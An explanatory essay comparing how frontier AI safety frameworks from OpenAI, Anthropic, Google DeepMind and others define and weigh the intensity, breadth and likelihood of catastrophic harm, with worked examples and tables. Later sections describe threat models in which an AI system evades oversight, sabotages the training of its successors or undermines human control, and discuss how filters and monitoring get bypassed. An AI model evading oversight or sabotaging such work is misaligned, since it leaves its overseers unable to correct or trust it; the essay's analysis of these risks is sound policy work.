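# How frontier AI safety frameworks treat the intensity, breadth and likelihood of harm

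## What are intensity, breadth and likelihood of harm?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds frontier AI models names the abilities it considers dangerous and commits to safeguards for any model that has them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks focus on a few very large harms, chiefly biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. To choose those harms and decide how much protection each one deserves, a company has to judge how bad a harm would be for each person affected (intensity), how many people it would reach (breadth), and how probable it is (likelihood). Governments and the people who keep databases of AI incidents make similar judgements, though they often use different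 measures.

Intensity is how badly each person is harmed, breadth is how many people are harmed, and likelihood is how often the harm happens. If a caterer serves undercooked chicken, the intensity could range from a sore stomach to a stay in intensive care, and the breadth could range from a family lunch for four to a wedding for two hundred. A likelihood of one in fifty means little without a unit, such as per guest or per wedding. If each of the 200 wedding guests has a separate one-in-fifty chance of falling ill, about four people get sick at a typical wedding. If instead one wedding in fifty makes every guest ill, the average is still four per wedding, but nobody gets sick at the other forty-nine.

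Severity is the size of a harm if it happens, combining its intensity and breadth, but product-safety regulators often use the word to mean the injury itself. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, describes EU guidelines with four severity categories, ranging from injuries that need only first aid to lasting damage or death.

Expected harm is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size. If a caterer poisons all 200 guests at one wedding in 50, the expected harm is 1/50 × 200 = 4 sick guests per wedding. Different kinds of harm can only be added together if they are measured in the same unit. To add one death to 200 sore stomachs, for example, someone has to decide how many sore stomachs are as bad as a death.

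### How standards bodies define risk

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". This wording dates back to at least the guide's 1999 edition, which is the source for Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary. The EU AI Act's definition of risk also combines probability and severity.

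The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's section *Framing Risk* defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment, so magnitude can include breadth as well as intensity.

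Neither definition contains a formula. "Combination" and "composite" could mean multiplying the two quantities, or sorting each into bands and reading a rating off a grid, which can give a different answer. Guide 51 defines sixteen terms but not severity, so a reader cannot tell from the definitions whether fifty broken arms are more severe than one or just more numerous.

ISO and IEC split the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. On an icy front step, these are how many people use the step, how often one of them slips, and whether there is a rail to grab. Exposure can make breadth hard to separate from likelihood. If more people use the step, there will be more falls, which an assessor could record as a higher probability of a fall or as a larger number of people hurt, but recording both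 would count the same increase twice.

### Reversibility and speed

Some documents add further dimensions, most commonly reversibility. In the EU product guidelines that OPSS describes, reversibility helps to grade a single injury, so a fracture that heals is less severe than an amputation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act, applies the idea to whole risks. A risk is hard to reverse if it leaves lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. The two uses may give different results, because a society can recover from a disaster that killed or permanently injured people.

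The same chapter has separate entries for reach and for "high velocity", meaning that a harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, combines speed and irreversibility in a single criterion, reasoning that such harms tend to come without adequate warning and leave developers little time to react. Under Guide 51, some of this would already count as part of probability, because people have less chance of avoiding or limiting a fast harm.

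NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, lists "time scale" as one way in which risks vary. Its examples are the immediate distress that a harmful deepfake image can cause and the slow effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. It does not give fast harms priority over slow ones, whereas the Forum treats speed as one reason to include a risk in a framework.

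### Three hazards with the same average

Suppose a government can afford to remove only one of three hazards. The only harm from each is death, so the hazards are equal in intensity and differ only in breadth and likelihood.

| Hazard | What happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a century with no deaths | Standard deviation of yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 1% chance each year of an event that kills 5,000 people | 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 | about 37% | about 500 |
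| B | 50 separate accidents every year, each killing one person | 50 × 1 = 50 | 0% | 0 |
| C | A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that kills 5 million people | 0.00001 × 5,000,000 = 50 | about 99.9% | about 15,800 |

All three hazards have the same expected deaths, 50 a year, but this average doesn't show how the deaths are clustered. The standard deviation does, because it measures how far a year's toll typically strays from the average. The hazards would also look different over a century. Hazard B kills 5,000 people, one at a time. Hazard A more likely than not strikes at least once, but it may strike twice or not at all. Hazard C almost never strikes, so a historian with a hundred years of records would probably conclude that it did not exist.

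A person who cares about expected deaths and nothing else should be indifferent between the three. Plenty of reasonable people would not be.

The case for removing C first is that an event that kills five million people would also wreck the hospitals, supply chains and governments that normally keep a disaster from growing, and society might not get the chance to learn from it. Someone who ranks risks strictly by expected harm could fairly reply that if the knock-on deaths are real, they belong in the total, and counting them puts C's expected harm above 50. Any preference for removing C first that remains after that correction is an aversion to very large disasters, and arithmetic cannot show that someone is wrong to have it or to lack it.

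One reason to prioritize B is that its victims are certain, so an official can count them each year to see whether spending has helped. Nobody can do that with C, because its probability has to be estimated from models and expert opinion. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the true expected toll is 5 deaths a year or 500. Some people discount C because of this uncertainty, and others fear it more. A is the hazard an official might personally have to answer for, since a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 26% over a thirty-year career.

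The averages also don't show who dies. B's fifty deaths might be spread randomly across a whole country or occur every year among the same small group of workers. NIST warns that measurements of AI risk can be oversimplified and miss differences between affected groups.

The standards bodies do not settle the ranking. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance, but it advises stopping development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until those risks can be managed.

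Documents about AI nonetheless lean towards one or the other in the risks they cover. The Frontier Model Forum holds that an unlikely risk can still be credible, and that catastrophic potential can justify including low-probability scenarios, which points towards C. NIST's companion volume on generative AI covers only risks with empirical evidence and sets aside speculative ones from more advanced future systems, which points towards B. Most developers' frameworks would probably exclude B, because they are concerned with severe, large-scale harm. The minimum scale varies by company, but an accident that kills one person is far below every company's minimum, however often it recurs.

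### What a frontier safety framework does

Biological weapons are the easiest example to follow through a framework, because nearly every developer covers them.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to harm, including the actor, the steps and the outcome. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sketches one. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon and perhaps start a pandemic, and a language model that guided would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols would make that expertise available to many more people. Analysts can work backwards from a catastrophe or forwards from the model's abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Intensity and breadth matter most at this stage, because the outcome has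 to be big enough to be worth modelling.

Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the ability that would make the path to harm possible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the "High" threshold OpenAI used for biology, which a model meets if it can give a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is judged against the tools available in 2021.

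Evaluation comes third and tests whether the model has the ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that want to write their own policy, suggests giving non-experts harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a weapon and comparing how they do with and without the model. Half-hearted testing would understate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the template calls for retraining it on the task, connecting it to tools, and trying whatever prompts work best. If the developer still cannot find reasonably strong evidence that the ability is absent, it has to act as though the model has it.

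A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs, stop users from getting dangerous help. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters. All twelve published policies that METR compared in December 2025 had deployment safeguards, and eleven had measures for securing the weights.

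Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, while inherent risk is the risk the model would pose without them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second threshold, based on residual risk, for deciding whether a model that has already crossed the capability threshold is acceptable to release or train further. Developers can measure residual risk against a fixed date in the past, as OpenAI does with 2021, or against the other models and tools already available. Comparing with other models and tools gives marginal risk, the risk that this one model adds. If every company compares itself with the others, each can add a little risk and the total keeps rising, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A judgement about residual risk ought to include likelihood, but the Forum acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that where numbers exist they often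 come from expert opinion rather than historical data.

The last step is deciding whether to go ahead with the model. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin that allows for weak tests and failed safeguards. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment. Developers' own policies are less uniform. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

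It is unclear how firmly these commitments bind companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers and found their commitments vague enough that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A developer that adopted every best practice already used by any of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The companies have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with fuller frameworks, but still finds that some lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

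Frontier AI safety frameworks date from 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in consultation with several parties. Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy on 19 September, with graded safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. METR published its own account a week later, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the UK government and others that they would publish frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and that in the most extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all. METR had written, in a passage revised in October 2023, that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Legal duties began to arrive in 2025. As ALLAI's *GPAI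 Code of Practice* (2025) records, the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, while the code remained a voluntary way to show compliance. California's Senate Bill 53, passed the same year, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The frameworks keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

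## How large must a harm be before a developer's framework counts it?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed forty people would fall below this harm threshold, as would a cyberattack that cost $50 billion. Some other developers give no figure.

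### How the definitions have changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the same economic figure as the 2025 version, but described the human harm as "the severe harm or death of many individuals" without saying how many. Its definition also included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, which the 2025 definition omits. In 2023 "severe harm" described what happens to one person, which is intensity, but in 2025 it became the name for the whole event, including both intensity ("grave injury") and breadth ("thousands").

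OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close in cybersecurity to Critical, the higher of the company's two capability levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed the model at Critical in *Path to Astra* and still linked to the April 2025 update as its framework.

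Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from figures to verbal descriptions. Its first policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, nearly the same figures OpenAI used nineteen months later. A footnote excluded broader societal processes in which AI plays an indirect role. "Directly" has to be read loosely, because one of the two dangers Anthropic had in mind was people using a model to build weapons, in which case a person does the killing.

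The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opens with a commitment about models "capable of causing catastrophic harm", but its glossary has no entry for the phrase. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in that version, none of which concerns what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with the same commitment.

A definition returned in 2026, but without numbers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its first footnote that catastrophic risk generally means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses the term in its "plain meaning" and leaves statutory definitions, including the one in California's SB 53, to separate compliance documents. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current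 when Anthropic (2026) updated its list of versions on 2 December.

A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would have met the 2023 definition of a catastrophe, but it might not meet the one in the 2026 footnote because it probably would not destabilise global systems. Yet the first capability threshold in the same policy covers AI systems that help people with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Small groups with known chemical agents seem far more likely to kill thousands than to destabilise global systems. Anthropic presumably means to include such attacks, and the words "generally" and "such as" leave it room to do so. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, it sets a clearer standard of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

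Google DeepMind distinguishes two sizes of harm in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A Critical Capability Level marks an ability that could bring a heightened risk of "severe" harm. A Tracked Capability Level, a category new in that version, marks a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. The glossary explains both kinds of level but doesn't define "severe" or "significant" or give a number for either. The missing definitions matter because Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by tracing the main paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. That minimum would presumably be lower if severe harm meant fifty deaths than if it meant fifty thousand.

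The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its six members' policies, that developers share no standard quantitative definition of the harms their frameworks cover. The Forum's own summary is severe harm to many people, or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars. That dollar figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's, although OpenAI is a member and had published its definition two months earlier.

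The Frontier Model Forum describes mostly relative tests for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which measure how much a model adds to a danger. Meta rates a model's risk as Moderate, High or Critical by its potential to enable catastrophic scenarios, and focuses on outcomes that existing tools could not produce. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" over current tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools. A company could apply such tests whether the harm was a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand.

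OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

| Document | Date | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Not stated |
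| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | "Catastrophic harm", with no glossary entry | No figure in the glossary | Not stated |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum, summary of members' policies | June 2025 | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |
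| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | "Severe" and "significant" harm, with no figure in the glossary | No figure in the glossary | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, as examples | No figure in the definition | Not stated |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Undated | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |

### What each definition adds together

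OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm counts a grave injury the same as a death. If someone released a nerve agent in a stadium, killing 300 people and permanently injuring 4,000, the attack would meet that definition. Anthropic's 2023 examples mention deaths and economic damage but not injuries, so the same attack would fall short of them unless the economic damage was enormous.

The part of OpenAI's definition that covers harm to people sets a minimum for intensity and another for breadth, and a harm must meet both. A product that gave ten million people headaches for a week would not qualify, because headaches are not grave injuries. An accident that killed 900 people would not qualify either, because the definition requires thousands of victims.

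The financial part of the threshold has no minimum intensity. A loss of $200 billion could be $1,000 from each of 200 million people, which most of them could absorb without much trouble, or it could be the ruin of a few large industries. Mild harms to a vast number of people, including physical harms, can therefore cross the threshold, but only through their economic cost.

#### What the "or" implies about a life and a dollar

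If both halves of the definition describe equally bad events, dividing one by the other gives an exchange rate. "Thousands" has to mean at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion:

$200 billion ÷ 2,000 people = $100 million per person killed or gravely injured.

The wording allows very different dollar values per person. Reading it as 9,000 people and $200 billion gives about $22 million per person, while 2,000 people and $900 billion gives $450 million. OpenAI's legal definition uses $1 billion and 50 deaths, or $20 million per death. Under the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or costs tens of billions of pounds. Reading that as £20 billion gives £20 million per death.

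The "or" in OpenAI's definition means only that either event is bad enough to count. A company could choose the two figures separately without ever comparing them, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI values a life at $100 million. OpenAI gives no calculation with its definition, and the figures are so round that probably nobody was trying to price a life.

The "or" can also exclude a disaster that does both kinds of damage, even when the combined harm is well above either threshold. If the thresholds are again 2,000 people and $200 billion, a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids that kills 1,500 people and costs $150 billion does not count, because it misses both. At $100 million per death, the rate these thresholds imply, the deaths are equivalent to another $150 billion, which brings the total to $300 billion, 50% above the threshold. An attack that killed 2,000 people and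 cost nothing would count, though few people would call it worse. A rule that added the two kinds of damage together would avoid this, but it would need an openly stated exchange rate between deaths and dollars.

#### One disaster or many small ones

It is also unclear whether small incidents count together toward the threshold. Forty attacks that kill fifty people each cause 2,000 deaths. If each incident has to cross the threshold alone, none of the forty counts. If the deaths are added together, they do cross it, but then the definition needs a time period, because forty attacks in a year are a very different problem from forty in a century. OpenAI's definition has no time period.

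OpenAI seems to lean towards adding up the harm from separate attacks. It describes the severe harm associated with High, its lower capability level for biology and chemistry, as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with known agents. The equivalent entry for cybersecurity includes a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. Neither entry requires any single attack to kill thousands.

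Both entries also include likelihood in what is supposed to be a measure of size. One of Anthropic's 2026 thresholds does so more explicitly, by covering AI systems whose sabotage could permanently and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. The sabotage doesn't have to hurt anyone at the time, because the harm is the increased chance of catastrophe. Google DeepMind (2025) has used the phrase "expected harm at severe scale" to explain its approach to manipulation, which combines likelihood with size if "expected" is meant statistically.

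### OpenAI's five criteria

Size alone does not get a risk into OpenAI's framework. The company measures an ability at every covered release, and prepares safeguards for it, only if the ability belongs to what it calls a tracked category. The risk has to meet all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
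3. Severe: a plausible threat model within the category ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological weapons meet these five criteria fairly easily. A model could guide a novice through making one (plausible), and testers can check how much its advice helps (measurable). OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths (severe). The novice could not have made the weapon with the tools available in 2021 (net new), and society would have few defences once the agent was released (irremediable).

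OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for this list, but the two companies use different baselines for "net new". According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools. Once one company has released a model that makes an attack possible, Meta no longer counts the attack as net new, though under OpenAI's baseline it still is. Anthropic reasoned in its first policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models does not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

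The Forum's list of features that justify including a risk in a framework is close to OpenAI's. It has marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility, but nothing that corresponds to OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. That criterion differs from the others because it concerns the state of the tests, not how bad the harm would be.

Few harms are larger than those nuclear weapons could cause, yet OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, a second list for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five of its criteria for tracking. The tracked categories are therefore not a ranking of harms by size. In its legal framework, OpenAI points out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside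 a classified setting. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a chatbot would provide what a builder lacks, and that a company could test whether it would.

Persuasion, a harder case, was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's beta framework. Its top level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In April 2025 the company dropped the category, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, cited the old top level and called the explanation "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion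 need a response from society, but not that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

He has a point about the top level, since a tool for controlling nation-states could surely cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI could reply that nobody can show how a persuasive chatbot would lead to a particular number of deaths or dollars of damage, but the same is true of AI self-improvement. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category of its own in the same revision, partly because it could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If unpredictable consequences are enough to include self-improvement, the definition of severe harm cannot be the only reason OpenAI left persuasion out.

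Google includes harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, arguing that it could reasonably result in large-scale harm. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks, but left them out of its framework because it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

### Why set the threshold so high?

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. Anthropic has made the same division since 2023, when it assigned misinformation, bias and toxicity to separate work and reserved its policy for extreme risks. In 2026 it added that the policy should stay focused on its central measures for catastrophic risks rather than expand to cover all the company's obligations.

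Another reason frameworks count only large harms is that the measures they require can be very restrictive. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that did this for every harm its products could cause would never finish a model. The Frontier Model Forum argues that large and possibly irreversible harms need to be prevented, sometimes by limiting development.

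The Forum also thinks that extreme risks are easier to agree on. Governments in most places recognise the danger of a chemical weapon, and international law may already cover it, whereas views of other AI risks can vary with culture. This is a good practical reason to start with extreme risks, but it is less help in deciding where they begin, since a chemical attack that kills sixty people is no more culturally ambiguous than one that kills six thousand.

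The figures are still open to the objection that they are arbitrary. OpenAI's reasoning supports a high threshold, but it would support hundreds or tens of thousands of deaths about as well as thousands. The company's own two documents also set very different thresholds. Even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", its Preparedness Framework requires 40 times as many casualties as its legal definition and 200 times as much financial damage.

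Any cut-off is arbitrary at the margin but can still be useful. The choice of figure matters more if it changes which risks a company covers. It probably doesn't for biology, because a threat model that ends in millions of deaths exceeds a threshold of either 1,000 or 100,000. It could matter more for cyberattacks, where much of the damage is financial. An attack that cost $30 billion would be large enough for the Forum's summary but far too small for OpenAI's definition. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity anyway, because it can also describe much worse attacks on military and industrial systems. The figure matters most for risks whose worst plausible outcome is a serious but limited disaster.

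The harm threshold has much less influence over the capability levels. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a model meaningfully helps a novice, and doesn't specify a number of deaths. Two people could agree on the exact harm threshold and still disagree about how much help is meaningful. In 2023 OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative.

Anthropic's decision to drop numbers avoids awkward cases just above and below a threshold. It also has a government precedent in FEMA, the US emergency agency, which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption and gives no figure. But without numbers, outsiders cannot easily tell when a company's idea of a catastrophe has changed. Anyone can compare "many individuals" with "thousands of people" and ask OpenAI why it chose the second, but it is much harder to tell whether Anthropic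 would still count 3,000 deaths from a chemical attack as a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding how much risk is tolerable requires public debate and cannot be purely technical. But companies still choose the threshold themselves in their voluntary frameworks, and they can change it in the next version.

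## Where does likelihood enter a developer's decision?

A developer has to judge likelihood when it chooses which threats to model, sets its capability thresholds, decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, and compares its model with other companies' models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make these judgements almost entirely in words rather than numbers, and none of their frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

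### Choosing which threats to model

OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires only a causal path to harm, not a minimum probability. A path with a one-in-a-million chance would meet it as easily as one with a one-in-ten chance.

Google comes closer to ranking threats by probability. It concentrates on four areas where its early research suggests significant or severe risks are most likely to arise: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that speed up AI research or undermine human control. It gives no probability estimates for these areas or the ones it left out. Anthropic names four threats in its policy and promises to use its Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months, to explain its criteria for choosing threats.

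Severity often decides which threats get the most attention. OpenAI prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both. It also prioritises nuclear research over radiological. This is a reasonable way to divide a small team's time, though it could be a mistake if chemical attacks were far more likely than biological ones. OpenAI recognises that past experience is a limited guide, since a harm that has never happened may still need strong safeguards.

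### Setting the capability thresholds

OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. Its Critical level covers abilities that create a meaningful risk of a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

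| Category | Risk OpenAI associates with High | Risk OpenAI associates with Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Terror attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent | A new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers automate existing kinds of attack and carry out more of them | One actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems |
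| AI self-improvement | AI research may be starting to accelerate | New abilities and risks appear faster than OpenAI can oversee them |

In biology, a model reaches High by making attacks more likely and Critical by making them much worse. The cybersecurity levels follow roughly the same pattern. Self-improvement is different because the speed of research increases between its two levels.

A model at OpenAI's High level can therefore carry more expected harm than one at its Critical level. Suppose a High model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people from 1% to 4%. That adds 0.03 × 2,000 = 60 expected deaths a year. Suppose a Critical model would add a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 3 million people, which adds 30 expected deaths a year. OpenAI would have to halt development of the Critical model until it had specified adequate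 safeguards, but could continue developing the High model under appropriate security controls.

The order of the levels is still defensible. A model that can help an expert invent a pathogen can probably also help a novice with a known one, so a Critical model would usually carry the High risks too. Nobody can check a probability like the 1 in 100,000 in the example, which is a reason to be careful with a model that might kill millions.

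Critical reflects more than severity. A model also reaches it by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, even if the agent is known and regulated. The resulting weapon need not be any deadlier than one a novice could make with a High model, but more people could try to make it because nobody would need the skill.

To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with preset scores that suggest it has. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs the results with other evidence. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities.

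#### How Google's two levels differ

Google's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels differ mainly in severity. For weapons, both levels cover models that help people with low to medium resources, and the tracked level requires a "material risk" of an attack, with no stated probability. Cyberattacks and manipulation have only a critical level.

Google's tracked level for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, works as a standard of proof. A model reaches it once it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control, even if Google doesn't think this is probable.

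#### Anthropic's "significantly more likely"

Anthropic's 2026 policy uses much the same likelihood test at several thresholds, but applies it to increasingly capable people. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. For new kinds of weapon, the argument has to cover well-funded and well-staffed groups. If AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, it has to cover groups backed by the most powerful states, and the developer must also show that its own employees could not do much more damage.

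This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. The company expects to keep meeting the test for known weapons but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it makes no similar prediction but promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

"Significantly more likely" could refer to a ratio or a difference. If a model raises a group's yearly chance of success from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, success is ten times as likely, but the chance has risen by less than 1 in 1 million. If another model raises the chance from 10% to 11%, success is only 1.1 times as likely, but the increase is more than ten thousand times as large. A test based on ratios would flag the first model, even though it has the smaller effect on expected harm.

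### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to judge how likely harm is with the safeguards in place. OpenAI collects the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. OpenAI's process includes an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so a filter might have to block a certain share of dangerous requests. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no equivalent figure for the residual risk, and instead has to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

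A safeguard's success rate alone is a poor measure of the likelihood of harm. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring can greatly reduce that chance by catching the person after, say, the fifth attempt, which is why OpenAI counts detection and account enforcement as safeguards alongside refusals. The residual risk also depends on whether an attacker needs one successful answer or hundreds to do harm.

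Google first assesses inherent risk by testing what a model could do without safeguards. If the model has reached neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google accepts the risk without needing to consider how many people might misuse it. To avoid missing a critical level between tests, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below it.

If the model has reached a level, Google develops safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It can consider the likelihood and consequences of misuse, how easily people could get around the safeguards, how many people will have access, and how often similar events have happened. Google accepts the risk if it has reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". For a critical level, Google also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. Google does not define an acceptable increase. It says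 safeguards should be proportionate and balance safety with innovation.

For misuse, Google requires its deployment safeguards to pass review only before it releases a model outside the company. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build security infrastructure.

Google reasons that safeguards can be weaker if data suggest that few people attempt misuse, and stronger if many do. This use of past events deserves some caution. Records of attempts can be useful because companies see plenty of them, but records of catastrophes are much less useful. Fifty years without a particular kind of attack would still be consistent with a yearly chance of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those years also provide little evidence of what attackers could do with a new model.

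Safeguards also have to be running to reduce the likelihood of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given in February. An estimate of residual risk that assumed full coverage would have been wrong for eleven months, even if the filters performed well in tests.

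### How Anthropic argues from "very unlikely" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most detailed reasoning about likelihood of the company documents discussed here. One part concerns "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where an AI system with access to sensitive work, such as the training of its successors, could sabotage that work and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic divides the problem by what it knows about a model's misalignment and by how widespread that misalignment is.

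| Source of harm | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
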